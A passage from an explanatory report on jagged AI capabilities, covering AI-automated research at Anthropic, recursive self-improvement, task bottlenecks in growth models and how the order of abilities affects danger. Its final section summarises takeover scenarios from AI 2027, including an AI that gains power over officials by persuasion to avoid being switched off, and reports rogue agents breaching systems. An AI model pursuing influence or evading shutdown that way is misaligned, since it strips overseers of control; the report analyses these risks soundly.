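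| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human researchers | Extra research effort keeps paying off although ideas get harder to find and chips are limited |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task better than people | The new methods also work where data is scarce and feedback slow |
| Advanced robots in large numbers | Physical work across the economy | Simulation and good design replace most physical trial and error, and factories expand quickly |

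The first three steps make AI better at AI research, and only the last two close the gaps in other domains. The first three could therefore all happen without any improvement in robots or event planners' software.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The most detailed evidence on the first step comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own staff and models. All the figures below are self-reported. Most are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last row is from the company's R&D Automation Index, as reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

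| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small AI training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
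| Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic warns against taking the second and third rows at face value. Lines of code measure quantity, so the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The training program left a lot of room for improvement, and its speed-up doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. But a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster, so Claude is clearly superhuman at this exercise. In the fourth row, another copy of Claude decides whether a session succeeded.

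The 26 percent is the share of work that AI leads, which means work at AL4 on Epoch AI's automation scale. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL3, it does large chunks of work under close direction. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above in August, but no area the company measured had reached AL5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use with nobody involved. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. Reports also differ slightly on the starting point, which The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of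 work building its next* gives as 1 percent in March.

A rise from under 1 to 26 percent is fast, but it doesn't mean that research has become 26 times faster. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged. The whole would be only 1.35 times faster. If it made 90 percent of the work four times faster, the whole would be about 3.1 times faster, and even an infinite speed-up of that 90 percent would give no more than ten. The remaining tenth would be a weak link, a step that AI does badly and that limits the output of the whole job. Anthropic has already met one. Its engineers produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

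Estimates of the actual gain vary a lot. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour was sped up about 1.55 times, and research engineering alone about 1.75 times, but calls this a low-confidence guess. It also reports an impression that well-informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also relied mainly on a survey, of 16 employees, to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of junior researchers, because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests.

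### Can AI choose what to research?

The second premise concerns judgement, where the evidence is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when the human took an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the human's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The trend across models is informative, but the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, when the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

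In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed and ran every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, in effect turning a research question into a verifiable task. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

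Agents have done less well when people judged the finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR.

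Anthropic replies that AI research depends less on brilliant ideas than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. It also suggests that judgement may be an ability like any other, which AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The first reply supports a speed-up in the kind of progress that developers already know how to make. It gives less reason to expect faster progress in the lagging domains, because learning from very little data may need one of the rare new ideas. The second reply may be right, but a rise on one test over five months is weak evidence for it.

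### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

For the third premise, the question is whether a better AI speeds up research enough to make the next improvement come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

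r × u × c > 1

- r is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If research effort grows by 1 percent, efficiency grows by r percent.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold.

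Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at about 6.5 from the relation between computing power and ECI scores. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

There is almost no direct evidence on u, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, the gain is 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15 percent per point, researchers would be more than nine times as productive. With Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 instead of 4, the gain is less than 3 percent per point.

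So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, but the result is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold. With a tenfold gain, r is about 2.1 and the threshold for u falls to about 7 percent. The staff's own estimate would exceed that threshold, but Redwood Research's would not. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

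An acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 to 1.1, and making it free cuts the total to 1. So efficiency can at most double until AI can also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect spurts because AI will help most with the parts of training that a computer can check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

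### Why faster research could widen the gaps

People who make the convergence argument usually assume that AI research improves AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow kind. For example, a model that kept getting better at speeding up training code could keep the loop going without learning to negotiate a contract.

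The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate too has an additional term, which describes how the effect of better algorithms on those capabilities changes as algorithms improve. The term is zero if each improvement helps broad capabilities as much as the last one did, and negative if the benefit shrinks, for example because the necessary data doesn't exist. Suppose, as an invented example, that the feedback within AI research adds up to 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and the additional term is −0.5. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate, but broad capabilities would not, because their total is only 0.7. Coding and mathematics would pull further ahead of everything else.

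Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is only weak evidence for this, because it covers only well-defined tasks.

The narrow loop could still produce a discovery that helps everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is only trying to improve its benchmark scores but finds a way to learn from few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Such a method would address AI's lack of long-term memory and make it easier for AI to learn jobs like the one at Georgetown. A long period of widening gaps could then end quite suddenly, with no sign of the change in the earlier trend.

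### Which gaps can software close?

Even a very good automated researcher could fix only the weaknesses that come from software. The table sorts some of the gaps by what AI would need to close them.

| Gap | What is missing | Could software research supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, tracing lines | Better processing of images | Yes, since a computer can generate and mark the exercises |
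| Long-term memory | A way to keep learning after release | Probably |
| Reliability | The ability to notice and correct mistakes | Largely, except where mistakes appear only in real use |
| Work inside a particular organisation | Knowledge that nobody has written down | Only partly, because the system has to spend time there |
| Skilled trades | Practice with objects, and enough good robots | Only partly, because someone has to build and test the robots |
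| Long-term effects of a drug or a business strategy | Years of results | Hardly at all |

Researchers disagree about what would make AI reliable. As of April 2025, Narayanan had seen no evidence that more computing power could do it without new ideas. Cotra thinks reliability may depend on one or two abilities that are still below human level, especially noticing one's own errors and learning from little data. If AI gained these abilities, developers might not have to collect huge amounts of data to make each application reliable.

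Some kinds of scientific research are easier to automate than others. Toner describes some materials research as well suited to existing robots, which can mix a powder or liquid and measure its properties automatically. In her husband's chemistry laboratory, by contrast, he builds a part in the machine shop, finds out why it doesn't quite work and builds another. On her last visit, a takeaway food container was taped to the equipment. An AI system with superb theoretical knowledge might speed up the first kind of research a great deal and the second only a little.

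Anthropic takes recursive self-improvement very seriously but accepts limits of this kind. It writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" and can't bring forward an election date set by a constitution. But it also expects that robotics might follow soon after automated AI research, and that skills in AI research would transfer to other sciences. The essay gives very little argument for either expectation.

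### What simulation and transfer could do

The main reply to these limits is that AI may not have to do most of its learning in the real world. Cotra suggests that training on games, code and simulations could transfer to harder domains. After 10 million attempts at various video games, a system might need only 10,000 real examples of a lawyer's or engineer's long-term work instead of 10 million. She uses these numbers to illustrate what AI companies seem to be attempting.

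The time this would save depends on how long one real attempt takes. The table uses her numbers and assumes 100 attempts run in parallel, day and night.

| One attempt | Time for 10 million | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug (1 minute) | 69 days | 100 minutes |
| A shift of care work (8 hours) | 91 years | 33 days |
| A business strategy (5 years) | 500,000 years | 500 years |

Transfer matters most in the middle row, where it makes an otherwise impossible training programme practical. If Cotra is right, care work and the skilled trades could catch up much sooner than the present shortage of data suggests. Progress in the bottom row would remain slow even with 10,000 attempts running at once, because each attempt takes five years to produce a result.

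A good simulation could in principle shorten even that, but it would have to contain the facts the system is supposed to learn. Engineers know enough physics to simulate a rigid plug reasonably well, but nobody knows enough biology to simulate what an untested drug will do over thirty years, so finding out requires testing it on patients. AI as Normal Technology makes the same point about medical reasoning, which depends on what medicine has discovered so far, whether a person or an AI does the reasoning. Automated researchers might still design better trials or find early signs that predict the later results.

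### What would count as evidence

Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how far transfer will go but largely agree on what would show it. The most convincing result for Narayanan would be a real-world ability that developers had created almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that did such a job reliably but far too slowly and expensively to sell would also count, because he expects the cost to fall. Another test would be to give a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data and see whether it becomes fluent. These tests are hard for outsiders to run because only the developer knows what a model was trained on.

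If the gaps were going to last, we would expect coding and mathematics to speed up while robotics and work that depends on judgement stayed on their earlier trends. Developers would keep paying for separate training data in each industry, and a system that had learned one hospital's procedures would need almost as long to learn the next one's.

Better data from AI companies would help show whether research can accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of research spending that goes to staff, experiments and running AI models, and for randomised trials of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. If researchers' gain per ECI point rose above the threshold, and outsiders could check it, that would support the third premise, but it would not be evidence about plumbing.

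A jump in robotics might come from automated AI research, or from a company that had bought ten thousand robots and recorded everything they did. To tell the two apart, the labour ministry would have to track how many hours of practice in real buildings a robot needs to learn a new task. If that number falls steeply while coding and AI research accelerate, the ministry has reason to doubt that the trades will stay safe from automation for long.

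## How does an uneven profile change forecasts of jobs and growth?

Two futures with the same average AI capability can threaten different jobs. The OECD scenario in which progress continues has two variants, Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, whose scores on the nine indicators have the same total. The last column shows which abilities two kinds of work might need, and is an assumption made for this example, not taken from the OECD.

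| Indicator | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 4 | Office work |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | |
| Problem solving | 3 | 4 | Office work |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 4 | 4 | Office work |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | Office work |
| Vision | 4 | 3 | Warehouse work |
| Physical manipulation | 3 | 2 | Warehouse work |
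| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 2 | Warehouse work |
| Total | 30 | 30 | |

If AI can take over a kind of work only when it is good enough at every ability the work needs, its lowest score among those abilities determines whether it can do the work. For office work, that score is 3 in Forgetful AI and 4 in Digital-Only AI. For warehouse work, it is 3 in Forgetful AI and 2 in Digital-Only AI. If employers need level 4 to replace people, Digital-Only AI replaces the office staff and Forgetful AI replaces nobody. If level 3 is enough, Forgetful AI replaces both groups and Digital-Only AI replaces only the office staff. The two scenarios have the same total score, so a forecaster who knew only the total would have to make the same prediction for both.

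The total is only illustrative. Hobbs and colleagues call the scores hypothetical, and the levels are ordinal, so 4 is better than 3 but not necessarily by as much as 3 is better than 2. The comparison doesn't depend on adding the scores up, though. Digital-Only AI scores at least as high as Forgetful AI on all four office abilities and lower on all three warehouse abilities, so the result would be the same however the scales were stretched. It could change if the work required different abilities. For example, a warehouse where the layout changes every week might also need a good memory.

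### Weak links in a single job

Suppose a building surveyor spends five hours visiting a site and five hours writing a report. If AI makes the writing 100 times faster, the report takes three minutes, but the site visit takes as long as before, so the surveyor finishes the whole job only about twice as fast. If the visit had taken one hour and the writing nine, the job would now take about 65 minutes, most of them spent on the site visit, and the surveyor would finish about nine times as fast.

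In the second case, making the writing 1,000 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9 times. If AI could instead do half of the site visit at the original 100 times speed, the overall speed-up would be 16.8 times. A forecast of the surveyor's productivity therefore depends less on further gains in AI's best ability than on whether its weaker abilities improve enough to do some of the site visit.

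### How tasks combine

A surveyor can't make up for a missing site visit by writing a longer report, but other tasks can partly replace one another. Economists measure how easily they do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a standard formula for combining tasks. One can rewrite it to show how total output changes:

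Y = (s₁ × x₁^ρ + s₂ × x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

- Y is how many times larger total output becomes.
- s₁ is the first task's share of total cost at the start, and so on for the others.
- x₁ is how many times more of the first task gets done.

When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. Each is essential, and output stays limited no matter how much of one task is done. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can replace another. At 1, the formula becomes a product, x₁^s₁ × x₂^s₂ and so on. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the amount of some tasks by 100 and the others stay the same.

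| σ | Output if AI multiplies half of the work | Output if AI multiplies 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, like left and right shoes) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 90.1 |

The row for 0.5 matches the surveyor's results, though for a different reason. The surveyor spends the saved hours on more site visits, while the table assumes nobody moves to the work AI can't do.

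A single capability level is a reasonable basis for an economic forecast if σ is very high, because what AI does well can then replace what it does badly. The lower σ is, the more the forecast depends on AI's worst relevant ability. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on research into how easily firms substitute machines for workers. This research almost always finds values below 1. One review of many studies puts the average at 0.3, and recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond to a change in costs by automating more tasks.

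The history of computers also suggests a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their money on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but it has since dropped to 3.0 percent because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

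### From weak links to economic growth

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the United States would be if some tasks became unlimited and free while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive labour, which they assume accounts for half of the two thirds of GDP paid to workers. The last row extends the calculation to physical labour.

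| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All cognitive and physical labour | 67% | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

(For cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent, but their formula yields 19.)

With σ at 0.3, perfect AI for cognitive labour gives a one-time GDP gain of 19 percent. Adding perfect robots brings the gain to 60 percent. The second step adds more than the first, although both cover the same share of the economy, because it removes a weak link that was limiting everything else. These estimates are very uncertain, since a σ of 0.75 (right-hand column) makes the gain from cognitive labour more than ten times as large.

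The calculation also leaves the displaced office workers idle, which matters to the labour ministry. Suppose they all retrained for physical work and became as productive as existing workers. The amount of physical work would double, and by the general formula GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. If robots could already do physical work as well as people, physical labour would be unlimited and retraining would add nothing to GDP.

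Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from using machines for more tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as fast as they did at the tasks already automated, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

This estimate rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in a given year. From its answers, they calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If tasks moved to machines at only half the speed ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. They justify this with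 Moravec's paradox, which AI as Normal Technology disputes.

They simulate a future economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. In one version, the historical pattern of American business continues, so growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, the model produces infinite income around 2060, which means it is no longer usable.

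The numbers are still changing. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives machines a lead of at least 5 points a year, while the March version gives 3, using a slightly different comparison. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth reaching 13 percent in the fast version, instead of just under 10.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate economies in which machines can never do a small share of tasks. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If 5 percent of tasks stay human forever, unlimited output on the other 95 percent multiplies total output by only about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.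 But in the version that continues the historical pattern, economies with and without such tasks look the same for the next 75 years, so forecasters looking to 2050 don't need to settle whether AI will ever do everything.

The simulations, however, assume that tasks are automated in a fixed order. A machine's productivity at each task equals a common level, which rises as ideas accumulate, multiplied by a constant factor for that task. This is the fixed-gap assumption, with the gaps expressed as ratios, so the model can't represent a breakthrough in robotics while office software stalls. Its growth paths therefore don't independently support scenarios that make the same assumption.

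### When every step must succeed

In some jobs, one failed step spoils the result, however well the others went. Jones mentions the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of a faulty seal. For such jobs, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The next table compares two AI systems on an invented job with five steps. Both systems have the same average success rate per step.

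| Worker | Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Average per step | Whole job, alone | Whole job, each step given to the better of AI and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 95% | 95% | 77% | |
| Even AI | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 63% | 77% |
| Jagged AI | 99% | 60% | 91.2% | 58% | 91% |

The jagged AI is worse than the even AI at replacing a person but better at assisting one. Working alone, it fails more often because of the fifth step. If a person does that step and the AI does the rest, they succeed 91 percent of the time, more often than either would alone. Using the even AI for any step could lower the cost but not raise this person's success rate, because the person is better at every step. The person working with the jagged AI might do better than the table shows, because they can spend all their time on one step.

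Neither an average nor the share of tasks that AI can do shows this difference. The jagged AI does 80 percent of the steps better than the person, but employers can't necessarily replace 80 percent of the staff, because the number they need depends on how much more of the finished product customers want. If one worker can now handle five cases in the time one case used to take, the firm needs a fifth of the staff unless it gets more cases.

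Jones argues that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining human work becomes scarce and valuable when machines provide plenty of everything else. He argues that automating all of the tasks lowers wages, as he expects for Uber drivers. His example of partial automation raising wages is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, with higher pay. Jones attributes this to radiologists doing more than reading scans, though rising demand for scans might also explain some of it.

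If Jones is right, a worker's pay could rise for years as AI takes over one task after another, then fall when AI learns the last one. A scenario with a single capability level can show when pay will fall only by assuming when AI's weakest relevant ability will catch up.

### When users can't see where AI fails

The person in the five-step job knew which step the AI was bad at, but users often don't know where an AI is weak. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) examines how this lack of knowledge affects adoption.

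His model arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered, random points and makes the best possible guess in between. The right answer varies irregularly from one task to the next, so guesses become less reliable further from a known point. For a task at distances a and b from the two nearest known points, the expected squared error is

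v = (a × b) / (a + b)

In the middle of a gap, v is 0.5 if the gap is 2 units wide and 2 if it is 8 units wide. Using the AI is worth 1 − v/q to the user, where q is lower if mistakes are serious or hard to check, and doing without it is worth 0. The user knows how good the AI is on average but can't see the gaps.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge with supports at the known points. If half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A cautious person who accepts at most 6 metres will stay off this bridge but would cross one whose spans are all 5 metres. If the supports are scattered at random, the weighted average is twice the ordinary average.

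Two AI systems with the same amount of knowledge can differ in how many people use them. If developers double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The cautious person will now cross, but still spends 80 percent of the walk on the longer spans. The other way to make the bridge useful is to show people where the supports are, which for an AI means showing them which tasks it does well. They can then use it for those tasks, even if relying on it blindly would be a mistake. Finding these tasks by experience is slow if there are many kinds of task.

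The model is theoretical and uses no measurements of real users. It assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line, but many people mostly do common tasks for which AI has plenty of training data, so they would meet fewer gaps. Benchmarks mislead in this way only if they give short and long gaps equal weight. A test that sampled tasks as users encounter them would measure the 6.8 metres. The model also treats each task separately, so it leaves out the damage one failure can do to a whole job.

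### Evidence from firms

Randomised trials show how much the benefits of AI vary in practice, even within coding. The figures below are from Hobbs and colleagues' review, which covers evidence up to October 2025.

| Trial | Effect of AI coding tools |
|---|---|
| Developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm | Completed tasks at a 26% higher rate |
| A second trial | Improved completion time by 30%, with no loss of quality |
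| Experienced developers working in their area of expertise | Took about 20% longer |

The experienced developers believed that AI had made them faster. This would make sense if they couldn't see where the tool was unreliable, but Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still investigating why the trials differ. AI systems have also improved much since then. The figures describe completed tasks, so they would not reflect later bottlenecks, such as in testing or in persuading customers to switch to a new product.

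Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between the gain on one task and the gain on the whole job. Suppose AI made coding eight times faster, in line with the rise in merged code, and changed nothing else. Coding would then have been about 41 percent of the work if the overall gain was 1.55-fold, as Redwood Research estimates, or about 86 percent if it was fourfold, as the staff estimate. The lower share seems more plausible for research staff, who also design experiments and interpret results. But lines of code exaggerate the gain in coding, so this is only a consistency check.

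Another study in Hobbs and colleagues' review covers 44 occupations. Expert graders rated AI's work as good as or better than a professional's 47.6 percent of the time. The tasks were digital and precisely specified, so someone had already decided what needed doing. Deciding that could become the bottleneck in many of these jobs.

### Reorganised firms and general-purpose robots

Firms can redesign jobs instead of waiting for AI to master every step. For example, a warehouse could pack everything in identical boxes so that its robots never have to grasp an odd shape. Toner expects large rewards for organisations that change their processes to suit AI, particularly new ones without old routines. She is sceptical of the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a remote employee does and therefore requires no reorganisation. She thinks such a system may eventually exist, but probably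 not before AI has transformed workplaces in other ways. She argues from experience of how organisations work, without data on how quickly they adapt.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows some reorganisation. Its list of tasks is fixed, but how each one is done can change, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to ploughing with an ox and then to using a satellite-guided tractor. Using the identical boxes would count as an improvement in the machine's productivity at packing. However, their slower simulation assumes that such changes happen as fast as they did in the past, and firms built around AI from the start might change faster.

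A more radical objection is that the weak links will disappear. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to whether people take bottlenecks seriously. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, takes the optimistic side and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The post doesn't dispute the formula, but argues that σ stops mattering once none of the weak links are human labour. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general work by about 2030, after which growth would be limited by things like energy.

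Bayesian Investor bases this date on two claims. The first is that the rapid growth of METR's time horizons will extend to physical tasks, but data on software can't establish that. The second is that robot software can now learn roughly as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing power, so the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. To support this second claim, the post cites two research projects on robot dexterity. They may show that robots can learn delicate movements, but they don't show that a robot trained on some tasks can quickly learn an unfamiliar trade. Robots would need that ability to remove the human weak links.

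Bayesian Investor allows that people may keep doing some jobs, such as dementia care and sports, but not jobs that growth depends on. Electrical work is a good test of this prediction. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to wire an enormous number of new buildings, so if robots still can't do that in the 2030s, a shortage of electricians will help limit growth.

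## How does the order of abilities change forecasts of danger?

In a forecast of growth, AI's weakest relevant ability often sets the limit, but danger can depend on its strongest ability. An AI that can break into hospital computers is a threat even if it can't fold a towel. How much harm it does depends on what else exists at the time, such as an AI that repairs the hospital's software. Toner argues that the order of events affects who has power, who feels provoked and who can manage the situation, which in turn affects how AI develops next.

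By 2035, AI in all three of the table's futures outperforms people at hacking, securing software, persuasion, unsupervised work, AI research and physical tasks. The futures differ in what happens before then.

| Order | Who gains power first | Warning | Precautions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack before defence | Whoever has the strongest models, including states and criminals | Break-ins, many of them visible | Giving defenders access first, repairing software, taking vital systems offline |
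| Persuasion before autonomous agency | The people who direct the system, such as a party or a company | Little, because successful persuasion looks like ordinary agreement | Independent advisers, limits on use, switching the system off |
| AI research before physical abilities | The leading AI company and its government | Mostly inside the company | Outside inspection, control of chips and electricity |

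### Cyber attack ahead of defence

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), expects AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism does. One reason he gives in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* is that AI is already improving especially quickly at coding. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its model Agent-1 to write code and browse the web, and the same training makes it a good hacker.

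Morris and colleagues warn that a sudden improvement in finding software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before defences mature. They also describe how harm could occur without an attacker. In the "Golem Problem", a system is superhuman in a narrow field such as coding but lacks the common sense to anticipate the consequences of its actions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attackers' lead may not last, because finding a flaw is also the first step in repairing it. If only attackers have a powerful bug finder, they will find many ways in. Once everyone has one, developers can run it on their own programs before release and leave attackers little to find. Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts, but Zvi Mowshowitz's October 2026 newsletter, *AI #190*, reports a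 case that fits his argument. A group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser, then claimed a $250,000 reward for it instead of using it.

A repair protects nobody until people install it, though, and hurried repairs cause problems too. Zvi's *AI #195*, from November, describes another rise in computer failures. The organisations involved mostly insisted that these were not attacks, and some blamed the need to patch quickly. A scenario should therefore track how fast organisations repair software separately from how fast AI finds the flaws. If hospitals need six months to install repairs, giving defenders a new model six weeks early leaves most hospitals exposed.

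This order at least produces warnings. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems this year. But the public may not react to such warnings. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a response to critics, defends the scenario's forecast that only 4 percent of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, even if advanced hacker AIs exist by then. It predicts that the most frightening abilities will stay secret, and notes that climate change had recently got 1 percent. In the scenario, the share naming AI reaches 20 percent after a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press.

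### Persuasion ahead of autonomous agency

If AI instead becomes superb at persuasion while a person still has to set its goals and supervise its work, the people who direct it gain the power. They may mislead others without intending to. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts. Such a model could spread false beliefs on behalf of someone who shares them.

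People would get little warning, because someone who has been persuaded usually thinks they had good reasons to change their mind, whereas a break-in leaves evidence. *AI 2027* illustrates the problem, although its persuasive AI, Agent-5, already has agency. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains influence by advising officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already believe it is safe and worry more about China. Most people dismiss the few who object, partly because earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes have not come true.

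If persuasion arrived without agency, officials could still withdraw the system, investigate the people behind it, or get advice from another system. Buterin suggests giving people AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He mentions a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that scans messages on a phone for rumours and suspicious links. Since protecting everyone would take a long time, he thinks it may be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and other direct decision-makers.

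Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the story's bad ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. This is a serious objection if the available AIs have long-term goals of their own. It has less force if AIs become persuasive before they develop such goals, because a checking program would then lack goals that could lead it to side with the persuader, though it could still make mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same page, raises a problem that applies in either case. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. A feasible defence can still arrive late because nobody made it a priority.

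### AI research ahead of physical abilities

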